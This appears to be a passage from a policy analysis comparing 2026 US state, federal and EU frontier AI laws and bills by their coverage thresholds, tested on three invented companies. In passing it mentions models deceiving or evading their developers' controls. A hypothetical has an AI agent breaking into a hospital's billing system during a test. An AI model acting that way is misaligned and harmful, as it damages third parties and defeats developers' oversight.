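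Removing the cost test from New York's law can add duties for some companies and reduce them for others. Suppose a company's only large model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. If A100 chips cost 80 cents an hour and ran at full speed, the training run would cost about $85 million. The original act would not have covered the company because it had spent less than $100 million, but the amended act requires it to publish transparency reports and report incidents. By contrast, a company that spent $350 million on one training run but has little revenue would have had all the original duties and now has only the lighter set of duties.

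Illinois adopted the same compute, revenue and harm tests in July 2026, but it also required annual independent compliance audits, an idea California had dropped. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

Because the definitions match, a company can keep one record of its compute and one revenue figure for all three states. But all three now have the same gap for small models with dangerous abilities.

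Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). For one duty, it added a user count. Large developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. Combining the tests this way is sensible because the number of users is a better measure of the risk to children than compute is. The bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

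Connecticut's law imposes fewer duties. Tam describes its frontier AI provisions as limited to internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

### The FRONTIER Act's changing tests

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, used a different combination of triggers. It counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its definition of catastrophic risk didn't require the deaths or losses to come from a single incident. An incident could be reportable without causing actual harm, but a model deceiving its developer wasn't a reportable incident.

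The draft would also have frozen state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill moved the $50 million revenue test up to the second tier, so a company with no revenue could now be a frontier developer. It added deception to the list of incidents. It adopted the single-incident rule from state law, which made the harm threshold narrower than the draft's.

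Supporters of independent verification liked the July bill. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that favours such verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that even perfect rules wouldn't work if they were fixed, because AI changes faster than any law. He would rely on competing verifiers instead. His argument is stronger for judging a company's safeguards than for deciding which companies need them, because verifiers can use their judgement only after they are hired, and the fixed thresholds alone determine who has to hire one.

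The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the clause targeted. Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and let states keep laws that are more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so the July tiers could still change. Obernolte, who led the original bill, has not formally joined the new version.

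Under a federal floor, state and federal law together would cover more companies than either level of government chose to cover. Among companies above the compute threshold, a retailer with huge revenue and little AI spending counts as a large developer only in California. A laboratory with heavy AI spending and modest revenue counts as a large developer only under the July federal bill. With both laws in force, the retailer would have to write a safety framework for California and the laboratory would have to write one for the federal government. This would close some of the gaps in each law, but each company would have to track two sets of figures.

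### MONITOR and SAFE

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in what his office called a major AI safety package, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues compare it to a formal version of the Trump administration's current practice.

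The coverage trigger matters much more when a law requires licensing. SB 53 requires a company just above the compute threshold to publish some documents, while MONITOR would prevent it from releasing its model without approval. If approval took 60 days, a company that updates its model every month would also need to know which updates counted as new models. A mistake in the definition of a new model could delay hundreds of harmless updates or exempt a dangerous one.

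The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only bipartisan one of the three bills, since Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest.

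Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This is earlier than MONITOR's trigger, public release. The difference matters because a company can use a powerful model for months on its own research before selling it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

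Its most unusual trigger is the rate at which a company's model capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them, grow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require the company to set limits on either rate and stay within them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be easier to apply than a limit on capabilities. Suppose the centre allowed a company's largest training run to triple in a year, from 3 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^26. If better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, they add a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the new model would perform as if its compute had grown 7.5-fold. With the 4.6-fold growth that Epoch AI assumes for the largest runs, the effective increase would be about 11.6-fold. The limit would therefore slow progress,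 but by much less than "threefold" suggests. A limit on capabilities would account for better methods automatically, but the centre would first need a reliable scale for measuring capabilities.

The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. By the same estimate of how fast methods improve, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by three quarters in that time, so a coverage threshold based on today's models could be well out of date by the time it took effect.

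None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form this year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A bill would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature.

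The White House's SI Force separately gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, at least a year before Illinois's audits begin.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill uses familiar figures for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which retells Politico's account of the document, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk.

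California uses the $1 billion figure mainly to define which disasters developers must plan for, but Anthropic's draft uses it to limit when the government can act. Under the draft, officials who expected a model to help cause $900 million in damage next week, but no deaths or serious injuries, couldn't stop it. A high threshold is reasonable for a planning duty but much harder to defend for an emergency power.

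In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues more broadly that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic agreed to revise the text within days, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

By 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises an outline that includes risk assessments before training, evaluators with employee-like access to companies, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This last trigger depends on how the developer itself uses the model, which neither a compute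 threshold nor a rule about public release would capture.

### Three developers

Three invented companies that all sell their models in Europe and the United States illustrate the effect of these combinations.

Company A has $20 billion in annual revenue, has spent $30 billion on AI development over the past three years, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Company B had $80 million in revenue last year, has spent $1.5 billion on AI development over the past three years ($500 million each year), and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Company C has $30 million in revenue. It used only 5 × 10^24 operations to distill a general-purpose model from a competitor's, and its model is nearly as good at hacking as the best models available.

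| Law or bill | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, unless the model qualifies in another way |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Not covered |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Not covered |
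| South Korea, compute rule, if the models are available there | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Anthropic's federal framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Every law covers Company A, and most put it in their strictest tier. Legislators had this kind of company in mind, so we can learn little from it about which combination of tests is best.

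The laws differ in how they treat B. In California, B must publish a short report with each new model, but it wouldn't have to explain how it would prevent a catastrophe unless its revenue grew more than sixfold. Under the July FRONTIER Act, B would need a published safety framework and an annual audit, because it has passed $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. New York's original RAISE Act would probably have imposed its full duties on B too, since training the model would cost about $356 million at $2 per A100 chip-hour.

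Anthropic's framework doesn't cover B, even though B trained its model with 20 times the framework's threshold for compute. The framework's financial tests apply to a single year, and B spends only half of the required $1 billion. If B had spent $1.1 billion last year and $200 million in each of the two years before, the framework would cover it, although its total spending and its model would be the same. The FRONTIER Act uses a three-year total, which is less sensitive to timing. The Act covers B, which seems the better result because B has trained a model two thirds the size of A's and can plainly afford to write a safety plan.

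The reporting rules again treat the companies differently. Suppose an agent from each company breaks into a hospital's billing system during a test, and the hospital spends $3 million on repairs but no patient is hurt. California would not require any of them to report it unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A and B would probably have to report it as a loss of control within 72 hours under the July FRONTIER Act. In Europe, A and B would have five days to report it if they had signed the code of practice and the breach counted as serious. C would not have to report it under any of these laws unless its model had already qualified as a systemic risk. The hospital could sue any of the three, and the SAFE AI Act's liability rule might make that easier.

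C is the kind of company that Newsom's veto message warned about. No American law in the table covers it, because each first requires compute above a threshold, and C's compute is one-twentieth of that level. The June 2026 executive order includes a benchmark for cyber ability, but C does not have to request a test.

Even with the distillation clause that New York dropped, the original act might not have imposed duties on C. At $2 per chip-hour, C's training run would cost about $9 million, enough to make its product a frontier model under that act. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such models. The clause would mainly have applied to large companies with small distilled models.

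EU law could cover C's model in three ways. One is through the law's preamble, which counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If the competitor's model has 400 billion active parameters and generated 7 trillion tokens for C, that took about 5.6 × 10^24 operations. Adding C's own 5 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. But it is uncertain whether C would have to count computation done by someone else's model, or could find out how large that model is.

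C's model might also qualify on capability, but being nearly as good as the leaders in one field is weak evidence that it matches them overall, so C could reasonably decide that it doesn't qualify. The model is therefore most likely to come under the systemic-risk rules if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. C would then have the same systemic-risk duties as A and B.

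The maximum fine for C would be €15 million, roughly half a year's revenue. But the Commission would first have to notice a small company's model among thousands. If C sold its model only to American customers, the duties for models on the European market wouldn't apply.
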